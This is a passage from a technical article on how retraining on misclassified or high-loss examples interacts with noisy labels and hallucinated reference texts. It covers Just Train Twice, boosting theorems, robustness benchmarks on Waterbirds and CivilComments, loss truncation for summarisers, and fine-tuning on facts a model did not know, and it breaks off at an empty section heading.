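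Wrong labels become more common whenever the model misclassifies mislabelled texts at a higher rate than texts in general (r > e). As λ grows, the new share approaches ηr/e, the share of wrong labels in the error set. Since r can't exceed 1, wrong labels can be at most 1/e times as common in the error set as in the data, so a smaller error set allows a higher concentration. The error set of Just Train Twice on MultiNLI held about 30% of the data, which limits the concentration to a factor of about 3.3.

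The SNLI figures allow a rough check of this argument on text. The fine-tuned model got about 7.5% of SNLI wrong, so e is 0.075. With η at 0.04 and wrong labels making up 54% of the error set, r is about 1, so the model disagreed with nearly every wrong label. These figures fit the argument, but the 54% comes from a small sample and the true share could be much lower.

A better first model produces an error set with a higher share of wrong labels. If the model misclassifies only 1% of the ordinary texts, 20% of the rare ones and 95% of the mislabelled ones, the error set shrinks to 307 texts, of which 190, or 62%, are mislabelled. Only 20 are rare texts, down from 50. Training the first model for longer, or choosing a larger one, removes hard examples from the error set because the model learns them. Mislabelled texts stay in the set because a model that has learned the task predicts their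 correct labels, which count as errors. The error set of a perfect classifier would contain all the mislabelled texts and no others.

### When the first model agrees with wrong labels

The first premise fails if the model has memorised the wrong labels or learned them as a rule. The table applies the same arithmetic to five first models, with λ = 5 throughout. The selection rates in all five rows are invented.

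| First model | Ordinary texts selected | Rare texts selected | Mislabelled texts selected | Wrong labels in the error set | Wrong labels in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained | 485 | 50 | 180 | 25% | 7.2% |
| Better | 97 | 20 | 190 | 62% | 8.6% |
| Has memorised most labels | 10 | 5 | 100 | 87% | 5.7% |
| Has memorised every label | 0 | 0 | 0 | (empty) | 2.0% |
| Has learned the wrong labels as a rule | 485 | 90 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

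Isolated wrong labels are usually among the last that a network fits, so the few texts left in the error set after long training are mostly mislabelled. Because there are few of them, they take up less of the second model's training. If the error set is empty, selection neither helps nor harms, though the second model can still memorise the original 200 wrong labels.

When label noise is systematic, selecting errors concentrates correct labels instead of wrong ones. Suppose the 200 wrong labels came from the program that labels every review containing "broke" as negative, and the 100 rare texts are "never broke" reviews that a person correctly labelled positive. If the first model has learned the program's rule, upweighting its errors counteracts that rule. The first model was trained on 100 correctly labelled exceptions and 200 mislabelled reviews, but after upweighting, these count as 460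 and 216 in the second model's training data. An engineer who deleted the error set, assuming it was a list of probable labelling mistakes, would remove most of the evidence against the rule.

This correction works only if someone labelled some exceptions correctly. If the program labelled every review, the model's predictions match all the labels, so looking for disagreements will not find the errors.

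### When wrong labels outweigh right ones

A single wrong label usually does little harm in ordinary training, because similar texts with correct labels outweigh it. Upweighting misclassified texts can reverse this. If four similar reviews are labelled correctly and a fifth is not, the correct labels together have four times the weight of the wrong one in ordinary training. But if the first model misclassifies only the mislabelled review and λ is 5, the wrong label has a weight of 5, while the four correct labels have a combined weight of 4.

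More generally, suppose random errors affect a share η of the labels in a group of similar texts, and the first model predicts the true label for every text in the group. The error set then contains exactly the group's mislabelled texts. In retraining, these texts have a weight of λη and the correctly labelled ones have a weight of 1 − η, so wrong labels carry more than half the group's weight if η is greater than 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 14% when λ is 6, the best setting for Just Train Twice on both text datasets. It falls to about 5% when λ is 20 and about 2% when λ is 50.

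Early stopping and regularisation, which penalises large parameters, limit how closely the second model can fit its data. This makes isolated labels harder to memorise, so both methods help while wrong labels are a scattered minority. Once wrong labels carry most of the weight in a group, the simplest rule that fits the group is wrong, and the model will learn it even if it can't memorise individual texts. A flexible model can also memorise mislabelled texts when wrong labels carry far less of the weight, but the damage should then be mostly confined to texts that closely resemble the mislabelled ones.

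### Repeated upweighting in boosting

The problem has a long history in boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up the weighted votes of many simple ones. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, trains these simple classifiers one after another and reweights the training data after each round. If the latest classifier gets a weighted share ε of the examples wrong, AdaBoost computes

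α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by exp(α) and the weight of every other example by exp(−α), then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The number α is also the weight of the classifier's vote.

When the error rate ε is 0.3, one round raises the weight of a misclassified example by a factor of 2.3 relative to a correctly classified one. These factors multiply, so after ten rounds at that error rate, an example that every classifier got wrong has about 4,800 times the weight of one that every classifier got right. After each rescaling, the examples that the latest classifier got wrong make up exactly half of the total weight, however few they are. A mislabelled example that resembles many correctly labelled ones is likely to be misclassified round after round, so its weight can grow very large.

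Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data. Boosting was the most accurate method when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better when there was a lot. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) also found bagging more resilient to noise. These experiments used older kinds of classifier, not language models, but the comparison is useful because both methods combine many classifiers and only boosting concentrates on mistakes.

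Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that the weakness isn't specific to AdaBoost. Their theorem covers boosters that minimise a sum of penalties φ(m), adjusting the vote of one simple classifier at a time. The margin m of an example is positive when the combined vote agrees with its label, and larger when the vote is more decisive. The function φ has to meet these conditions:

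- It is convex, so each further step in the wrong direction costs at least as much as the one before.
- It has a continuous slope, never increases, and slopes downwards at m = 0.
- It approaches zero as m grows, and so is never negative.

AdaBoost's penalty, exp(−m), qualifies, as does ln(1 + exp(−m)), the penalty in the related method LogitBoost. For any such booster and any nonzero rate of random label noise, there is a simple dataset that the booster learns efficiently from clean labels but can't learn to better than 50% accuracy from noisy ones. The dataset can depend on the booster and the noise rate, so the theorem describes a worst case and doesn't predict results on typical data. The journal version, Long and Servedio (2010), states that the result holds even if the booster stops early or limits the total size of its voting weights.

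A small example shows how noise can do this. Every item has two features, A and B, and a true label of "positive". The classifier predicts "positive" if aA + bB is above zero.

| Share of the data | A | B | Score with clean labels (a = 1, b = 0) | Score after fitting noisy labels (a ≈ 2.9, b ≈ 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| One half | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
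| One quarter | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

With clean labels, A alone classifies every item correctly. The last column shows the weights that minimise LogitBoost's penalty when a random 10% of the labels are flipped. Half of the data now has a score below zero, so accuracy is 50%. This happens because a large a would make the penalty on the flipped items in the first row very high, so a stays small, while the items in the last row push b up until it exceeds a. Stopping after the first step, when only A is used, would avoid the problem here, so the result about early stopping needs other datasets.

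*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) argues that the failure comes from linear separators, which score an example by a weighted sum, and not from the penalty or the algorithm. The small example supports this, since a model that could give each row its own score would get every row right when 90% of the labels in each row are correct. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) reports that almost all papers citing the theorem reduce it to the claim that noise defeats convex boosters, usually without mentioning the type of model.

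The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a neural text classifier, which isn't limited to a weighted sum of fixed features. This flexibility creates a different risk. In the example, many items have identical features, so a model can't fit a wrong label without misclassifying the correctly labelled items that share those features. Real texts are nearly all different, so a large network can memorise each wrong label separately.

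Freund's own remedy, BrownBoost (2001), drops the convex penalty. As an example's margin falls below zero, its weight rises to a peak and then declines, so BrownBoost eventually stops fitting examples it has repeatedly misclassified. The user sets the training error rate to tolerate, such as 10% if about a tenth of the labels are probably wrong. In early tests on noisy data, BrownBoost was more accurate than AdaBoost but no more accurate than LogitBoost. LogitBoost uses a convex penalty, so the theorem applies to it, but it also limits the weight of any single example, which may be enough on ordinary data.

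BrownBoost assumes that the simple classifiers' predictions will often match the labels of correctly labelled examples and almost never match those of mislabelled ones. A rare, correctly labelled text that most of the classifiers get wrong breaks this assumption, so BrownBoost stops fitting it, as it does with mislabelled texts. Its protection against wrong labels therefore comes partly from ignoring the examples that hard-example mining is meant to find.

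### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, proved a version of the concentration argument. In their setting, each example has n features, each equal to 1 or −1. The features are independent once the true label is known, and each provides at least some minimum amount of information about it. A random process flips a share η of the labels, with η below one half, and a linear model fits the result. Among the fraction θ of examples with the highest error, the probability that a label is wrong is then at least

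min(1, η/θ) − C/√n,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. With 10% noise and very many features, at least about half of the worst 20% of examples are mislabelled, and nearly all of the worst 5%. The reason is that so many informative features make the model almost always right about the true label, as in the case of the perfect classifier. The proof assumes random noise and a model fitted to the full distribution of data, so it doesn't cover systematic errors or memorisation.

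Oh and colleagues also flipped training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, the two image datasets on which Liu and colleagues had tested Just Train Twice. Jo, Kim and colleagues ran similar tests on other methods in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). AFR (automatic feature reweighting) trains an ordinary model, then retrains only its last layer with more weight on examples that the model fits poorly. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. END is Oh and colleagues' method, and POTER is Jo, Kim and colleagues'. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when each training label has the stated chance of being flipped.

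| Method | Tested by | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | Jo and colleagues | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
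| KNN-RAD | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Ordinary training loses only about six points at 30% noise, so the wrong labels alone can't explain the collapse of Just Train Twice. At 10% noise, retraining on errors is already worse than not retraining.

The formula suggests why. About 5% of the training images in Waterbirds show a bird against the "wrong" background. If the first model relies on the background alone and 10% of the labels are flipped, its predictions differ from the labels on 14% of the images, and 68% of those labels are wrong. Oh and colleagues added the error set to the training data 50 times. By the formula, this makes 61% of the labels in the second model's training data wrong, and 86% when the noise rate is 30%.

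Waterbirds has only two labels, so a model that learns mostly reversed labels should do worse than guessing. Just Train Twice did so, with an average accuracy of 13.5% at 20% noise and 10.7% at 30%, despite strong regularisation of the second model. At 10% noise, its average accuracy was 67.0%, better than the calculation suggests. The first model may have memorised some of the wrong labels, which would keep them out of the error set. Oh and colleagues also chose among versions of the second model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which would favour a version that had not yet learned the reversed rule.

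The results on CelebA are less consistent. Just Train Twice fell from 82.2% to 74.8% at 10% noise and to 24.5% at 20%. The standard deviation between runs at 20% noise was 36 points, so probably only some of the runs collapsed. Learning from Failure fell from 78.8% to 8.0% at 10% noise, but lost nothing at that noise rate on Waterbirds.

A set of coloured digits in Jo and colleagues' comparison may be an exception. A quarter of its labels are wrong by design, yet Just Train Twice reportedly reaches a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% on it, compared with 3.4% for ordinary training. The colours are correlated with the labels. If they follow the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, the predictions of a first model that relies on colour differ from wrong labels no more often than from right ones. Then r equals e, and selecting errors doesn't concentrate the wrong labels.

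Group DRO also does badly, even though it weights whole groups rather than individual errors. Jo and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to its reliance on loss, which wrong labels raise. The flipped labels may also change the groups themselves. The Waterbirds training data contain 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest group. Flipping 10% of the labels relabels about 350 of those landbirds as waterbirds. If the groups are based on recorded labels, about seven-eighths of the waterbirds-on-land group is mislabelled, and giving this group more weight pushes the model to fit those wrong labels.

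Oh and colleagues also tested data with natural errors. The task was to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein from sequences that describe the molecules, and the measured binding strengths vary between laboratories. On one dataset, adding extra copies of the 500 examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.860 to 1.196. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.14 and 0.24, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to artificially flipped labels.

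### Selecting by uncertainty instead of error

END ("entropy-based debiasing") selects examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its disagreement with the label, much as uncertainty sampling did in the SNLI experiment. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. If noise is random and the model hasn't memorised it, uncertain examples are no more likely to be mislabelled than others. Oh and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, the most uncertain examples are also mostly those in which the usual cues are weak or misleading, such as a waterbird on land.

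This argument can fail if a neural network memorises wrong labels, since its predictions on mislabelled examples can become uncertain as it starts to fit them. It can also fail if the network is confidently wrong about the rare examples, which then have low uncertainty. Oh and colleagues therefore train the first model with a loss that gives less weight to badly fitted examples, penalise overconfident predictions, and average predictions from several points in training. They then train the second model in the ordinary way, with extra copies of the most uncertain images.

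END needs both its special loss and its penalty. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 81.8% with both, 57.0% without the penalty, 45.9% without the special loss and 71.6% without either. Using only one was worse than using neither, so error can't simply be swapped for uncertainty. END also depends on the label noise being random. If human errors cluster in unclear texts, selecting uncertain texts would concentrate those errors too.

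### Weighting by similarity to trusted examples

POTER weights each training example by its similarity to validation examples whose labels and groups are known, rather than by error or uncertainty. It measures similarity using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

1. Build a reference set from the validation images, with the two backgrounds equally common for each kind of bird.
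2. Describe every image by the features of a network that has already learned from ImageNet but has had no training on the Waterbirds labels.
3. For each recorded label separately, find the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images. The cost of moving one image onto another is the squared distance between their features.
4. Compute a number f for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight.
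5. Give each image a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Equalise the total weight of the labels, cap the largest weights and train one model.

Suppose a landbird on land is wrongly labelled "waterbird". A first model that classified it as a landbird would give it a high loss, so retraining on errors would upweight it. POTER instead compares the image with genuine waterbirds. Its features are far from theirs, so f is high and the weight is low. A correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a high weight because it is close to reference images of the same kind and the training data contain few such images. The wrong training labels also can't affect the features, because the network that produces them was not trained on those labels.

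Weighting training images only by their similarity to reference images isn't enough. When Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without added noise fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. With simple distances, any number of training images can receive a high weight because they are near the same few reference images. Optimal transport limits each reference image to a fixed share of the total weight, so training images in a crowded region have to split that share. Bitrate-constrained reweighting instead limits how complex the weighting rule can be.

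POTER also withstands noise that isn't spread evenly. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in only the two smallest Waterbirds groups, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3% and KNN-RAD's was 7.5%. In these groups, a flipped label matches the background, so a model that relies on backgrounds would predict the wrong labels. Correcting an example's label from those of its neighbours also fails when most of the relevant neighbours are mislabelled.

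However, POTER needs trusted labels. Its standard reference set for Waterbirds has 599 images. With clean training labels, about 60 were enough to reach 89.8% accuracy, and flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered accuracy to 82.5%. The method also needs reference examples of every relevant kind, and Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing.

The advantage mostly disappears on text. Jo and colleagues repeated the test with BERT on CivilComments and measured worst-group accuracy.

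| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| POTER | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

Group DRO again loses about 19 points, but AFR loses only three, compared with 35 on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues explain that AFR tunes the strength of its weighting on a validation set. With noisy training labels, strong weighting hurts validation performance, so tuning favours nearly equal weights. λ in the formula is then close to 1, which leaves the share of wrong labels almost unchanged. AFR also balances the two labels, and the main imbalance on CivilComments is the shortage of toxic comments. AFR therefore withstands the noise largely because it stops emphasising errors.

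Neither team tested Just Train Twice on text with added noise. The method usually gives misclassified texts a weight of 6, compared with 50 extra copies on Waterbirds, so a complete reversal of the labels should be much less likely at noise rates of a few per cent. Wrong labels would still become more common in retraining, and how much this would lower accuracy on text is an open question.

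## Hallucinated reference texts and machine-written labels

In summarisation and other writing tasks, each training example pairs a source with a reference text instead of a label. Unlike a label, a reference can be mostly right but wrong in a few words. A hallucinated reference states something that its source doesn't support. News datasets contain many of them because headline writers often know things that the article leaves out. The added statement may well be true, but a model given only the article can't derive it, so training on it teaches the model to produce unsupported statements.

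Misclassification is also not a useful criterion for summarisation, because a summariser almost never reproduces a reference word for word, so nearly every example would count as an error. Examples have to be selected by their loss. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss of a reference is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token given the source and the tokens before it.

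### How two unsupported words dominate the loss

Suppose the source reads "Harwick library will close for repairs after heavy rain damaged its roof" and the reference summary reads "Harwick library to close until March". The source gives no reopening date. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Supported by the source | Probability | Loss | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
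| library | Yes | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| to | Yes | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| close | Yes | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| until | No | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| March | No | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The total loss is 6.6, and 80% of it comes from "until March". If the reference had ended in "for repairs" instead, and the model had given each of those words a probability of 0.7, the loss would have been 2.0. A procedure that selects high-loss pairs will pick this reference because of its two wrong words.

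The last column shows how strongly training pushes up the model's score for each token. This push is proportional to 1 − p, and 63% of the total goes to the unsupported words, "until March". Upweighting the pair by a factor of 6 multiplies every push by 6, so most of the extra training also goes to these words, because the supported words were already likely. The model can memorise this pair, or it can learn a general pattern that closure notices end with a date. If learning the general pattern raises the probability of "until" above 0.5 in similar contexts, a model that always writes the most likely token will add an end date to every such notice. After writing "until", it has to supply a date that the source doesn't give.

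The arithmetic shows which words upweighting favours, but we can only infer that it would make a real summariser hallucinate more, because the studies behind that inference measured or removed high-loss text rather than giving it more weight. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) comes nearest to a direct test. It describes an experiment on two datasets of news and interviews, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, in which a summariser was trained normally for 3,000 steps and then ignored the tokens with the lowest loss, so that high-loss tokens made up more of the training. The summaries copied less from their sources, as intended. The paper doesn't report factual errors for these models, but in ordinary training on the same datasets, errors rose as copying fell, which is consistent with the inference.

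### Loss truncation

The opposite approach is to ignore the examples with the highest loss. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) first read 300 article titles from Gigaword, a dataset for headline writing. They found that 35% of the titles required facts missing from the model's input text. For example, one title said a Microsoft upgrade would be available "Thursday", but the text didn't mention the day. These titles had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that followed from the text. More than 80% of the titles with a loss above 40 required invented facts, so selecting the highest-loss titles would have more than doubled the share of such titles.

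Loss truncation works as follows.

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss.
2. Keep a record of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the value that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above this value to zero, and update the model on the rest.
4. Recompute the cutoff every 10,000 examples.

The first step matters because early losses are not very informative, so truncating from the start would discard valid references too. This step also lets the model learn grammar and style from titles whose facts are unsupported.

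Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with a bound on d, the total variation distance between the model's texts and the references. This distance is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart. The bound is

d² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²,

where p_t is the distribution of the references that remain, p̂ is the model, and KL measures how badly the model fits them. Without truncation, a single reference to which the model gives zero probability makes the KL term infinite. Dropping such references makes the bound finite. However, d can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if c is below about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 on Gigaword, where 2c + c² is already 1.56, so the case for that setting rests on experiments. It also means discarding 60% of the titles when only about 35% need invented facts. At least 38% of the well-supported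 titles must go too, if the sample of 300 is representative.

Human ratings of quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70 on a scale up to 1, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. In a separate survey, crowd workers rated how much of each title's information appeared in the article. Titles from the truncated model scored 3.79 and human titles scored 3.63. An ordinary model's titles scored 3.51 when produced by beam search, a standard way of finding high-probability text. The truncated model could beat the human titles because so many of those contain unsupported facts. But the truncated model also used a second technique, which samples many titles and picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. The survey didn't test that technique on the ordinary model, so it doesn't show how much truncation contributed.

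### When summarisers learn to hallucinate

Goyal and colleagues followed two pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS, through ten stages of training to summarise text. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, factual errors gradually increased with training, although the researchers had expected them to decrease. Earlier work had estimated that about 70% of XSum's training references contain hallucinated content, and the models were slowly learning to imitate it.

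The probabilities of individual tokens show the same order. In a reference about a suspect package at a politician's office, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supports, and learned the unsupported word "Party" later. Goyal and colleagues report that hallucinated tokens generally had lower probabilities throughout training, but they illustrate this with a single reference and give no average.

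They then applied truncation to tokens instead of whole summaries. After 5,000 of 10,000 training steps, they ignored the half of the tokens with the highest loss. An automatic checker found fewer factual errors than after ordinary training, while truncating whole summaries brought no improvement. They argue that averaging the loss over a whole summary hides the errors, since an unfaithful summary may have three or four wrong words in twenty.

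Token truncation still misses part of an invented phrase. One XSum article quotes a rugby player called Lam, and its reference adds his first name, his position (flanker), and his contract's length and end date. Truncation removed "Jack", "flank", "two", "until" and "2018", but it kept "er" and "year". After "flank" or "two", the rest of the phrase is easy to predict, so it has a low loss. In the library example, "March" would also have a low loss once the model had learned to predict a month after "until".

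### Why truncation leaves hallucinations in place

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the original method on five datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Cochrane (summaries of medical reviews), MedEasi (simplified medical sentences) and ASSET (simplified general sentences). They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that the source lacked. The table gives the share of hallucinated outputs.

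| Training method | Cochrane | MedEasi | ASSET | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 35.7% | 17.0% | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Truncation by total loss | 42.7% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Truncation by entity loss | 20.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Remove unsupported sentences | 42.1% | 7.0% | 12.8% | 32.0% | 70.0% |
| Remove whole examples | 37.1% | 9.7% | 22.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

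Truncation by total loss helped on every dataset, but most outputs on the two news datasets still contained a hallucination because the losses of good and bad references overlap. After one pass over XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported entities and 0.043 for the others, so no cutoff could separate them. Even on Cochrane, where the averages were further apart at 0.651 and 0.437, the two distributions overlapped heavily.

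The finer-grained remedy adds up the loss of the entity tokens only and drops a reference if this sum is above the cutoff. Entities are few, so the loss of all the other words normally outweighs theirs. On Cochrane, unsupported entity tokens had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33, and the remedy halved the hallucination rate. On XSum the order was reversed, with 0.95 for unsupported entities and 1.35 for supported ones, so a high entity loss did not indicate hallucination. One possible cause is that Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that had already been trained on XSum, which may have lowered its loss on the unsupported names.

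Repeated hallucinations are a form of systematic noise, and they are especially hard to catch by loss. Many Cochrane references state that the evidence is current to a certain date, which the source doesn't give. A model soon learns the recurring phrase, so the loss on it falls and only the date remains hard to predict. Flores and Cohan found that trained models reproduced the phrase with wrong dates.

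The methods in the last two rows of the table don't use the loss. Flores and Cohan compared the entities in each reference with those in its source and removed either the offending sentence or the whole example. They could do this because a summary has a source to check it against, which a wrong class label often lacks. On CNN/DailyMail, removing sentences more than halved the hallucination rate and lost less than 1% of the examples. On Cochrane, removing whole examples left only 245 of 3,568.

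### The cost of dropping high-loss text

A legitimate paraphrase can be as hard to predict as an invented fact. "Downpour shuts Harwick library" follows entirely from the source, but "Downpour" and "shuts" would both have a high loss because the source uses other words. In a real example from Goyal and colleagues, an article reports that a goalkeeper partly won his appeal against a two-match ban, and the reference calls him "partially successful against" it. These three words kept a high loss late in training, while copied words such as "goalkeeper" did not. Goyal and colleagues wanted the model to learn such paraphrases, so they ignored the easy tokens and kept these, which truncation for factual accuracy would have discarded.

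Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured this downside on XSum in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*. They used two automatic checkers that judge whole sentences and one that looks for false, unsupported entities. The table gives results for DAE, one of the sentence checkers, and for the entity checker. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the reference, and the share of new words measures how much a summary rephrases its source.

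| Training method | Sentences judged factual | False entities | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Drop 50% of summaries | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| Drop 70% of summaries | 38.8% | 15.9% | 26.6% | 42.7 |
| Drop 50% of tokens | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| Drop 70% of tokens | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |
| Rejection | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |

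Dropping 70% of the tokens made more sentences factual according to both sentence checkers, but the entity checker found more false entities, and the summaries copied more. Some loss of ROUGE is harmless, since a summary that leaves out an invented fact overlaps less with a reference that contains it, but a fall of almost ten points is probably too large to explain this way. At 50%, truncating whole summaries did slightly better on all three checkers than truncating tokens, which contradicts Goyal and colleagues and makes it unclear which version is preferable.

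Finer-grained truncation can also reduce output quality. On Cochrane, where Flores and Cohan's remedy worked best, a related ROUGE score fell from 44.7 after ordinary training to 21.8. The hallucination rate may have fallen partly because the summaries mention fewer entities. For ASSET, the paper prints the same two quality scores as for MedEasi, probably by mistake, so the effect on quality there is unknown.

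The last row of the table is Cao and colleagues' own method, which lets the model decline to predict a token. The model has an extra output, "reject", with probability r, and the loss for one token becomes

(1 − r) × (−log q) − α log(1 − r),

where q is the reference token's probability among the ordinary words and α sets the price of rejecting. With r at 0 this is the ordinary loss. For "March", with q at 0.05 and α at 1, the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.1 if the model sets r to 0.67. The model can thus reduce its loss without making "March" more likely. Rejecting doesn't pay for "Harwick", because with α at 1 it lowers the loss only for tokens with a probability below about 0.37. Cao and colleagues applied the new loss only to entities, so "until" would still count in full.

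The model improves on truncation by learning about context. For example, it can learn that an amount of money after "has been awarded" is often missing from the source, and a modified search can then avoid summaries with a high r. In a test on entities from machine-written summaries, the model rejected 77.6% of the 134 false ones, 13.0% of the 583 supported ones, and a quarter of the 118 that were true but absent from the source.

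Rejection still relies on the loss, so it can't fully separate hard examples from noisy ones either. Cao and colleagues give the example of a correct summary that requires arithmetic, which may have a high loss because the sum is difficult. The model might then learn to reject it.

### Correct facts that the model didn't know

Even correct reference texts can encourage hallucination if they contain facts the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. The model had to answer questions such as "Where is Paris located?" without a source. For each question, the researchers gave it ten different prompts and collected 170 answers. If every answer was wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size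 with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they had lowered its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on new questions if stopped early and 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

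A simple regression summarises the effect across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and fitted).

If half of the facts are known and half unknown, fitting only the known half gives about 40.6% accuracy, and fitting both halves gives 36.4%.

A search for errors would collect these unknown facts. In the full question set, 36% of the facts were unknown. For another 17%, the model's most likely answer was wrong with every prompt, and for 23% it was right with only some prompts. Unknown facts would therefore make up 47% to 68% of the error set, depending on the prompt. Upweighting them should make the model fit them sooner, so early stopping would no longer protect against them. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test upweighting, so this too is an inference.

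Gekhman and colleagues found that the most useful training examples were facts the model sometimes got right. Training only on these gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", those facts no longer did visible harm. With half of the data relabelled in this way, the model answered 55.6% of test questions after long training, and its accuracy on those was 61.8%, the same as after early stopping.

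Gekhman and colleagues used only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but they dispute the explanation. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on other facts it had known before training, then fell to 78%. Its accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only known facts.

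The 2024 paper suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places, giving some places names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with the lifelike names and by at most 4 points with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the damage grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of invented and real names. A general habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy equally in every case.

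This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out the older explanation, that the model learns a habit of guessing. A model that learned to guess only for names that look like places would produce the same pattern. Gekhman and colleagues also found damage on kinds of question absent from the training data, which a habit explains more easily. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

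Kaplan and colleagues found a way to teach a model new facts with little loss of accuracy on old ones. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy, and then train the model on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. The loss of accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary training. If the new facts aren't needed, updating only the model's attention layers preserves accuracy on old facts about as well, because the model then learns the format of the task but almost none of the new facts. Neither method detects wrong reference texts, and a model trained with the penalty could learn a false fact as readily as a true one.

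### Labels written by a language model

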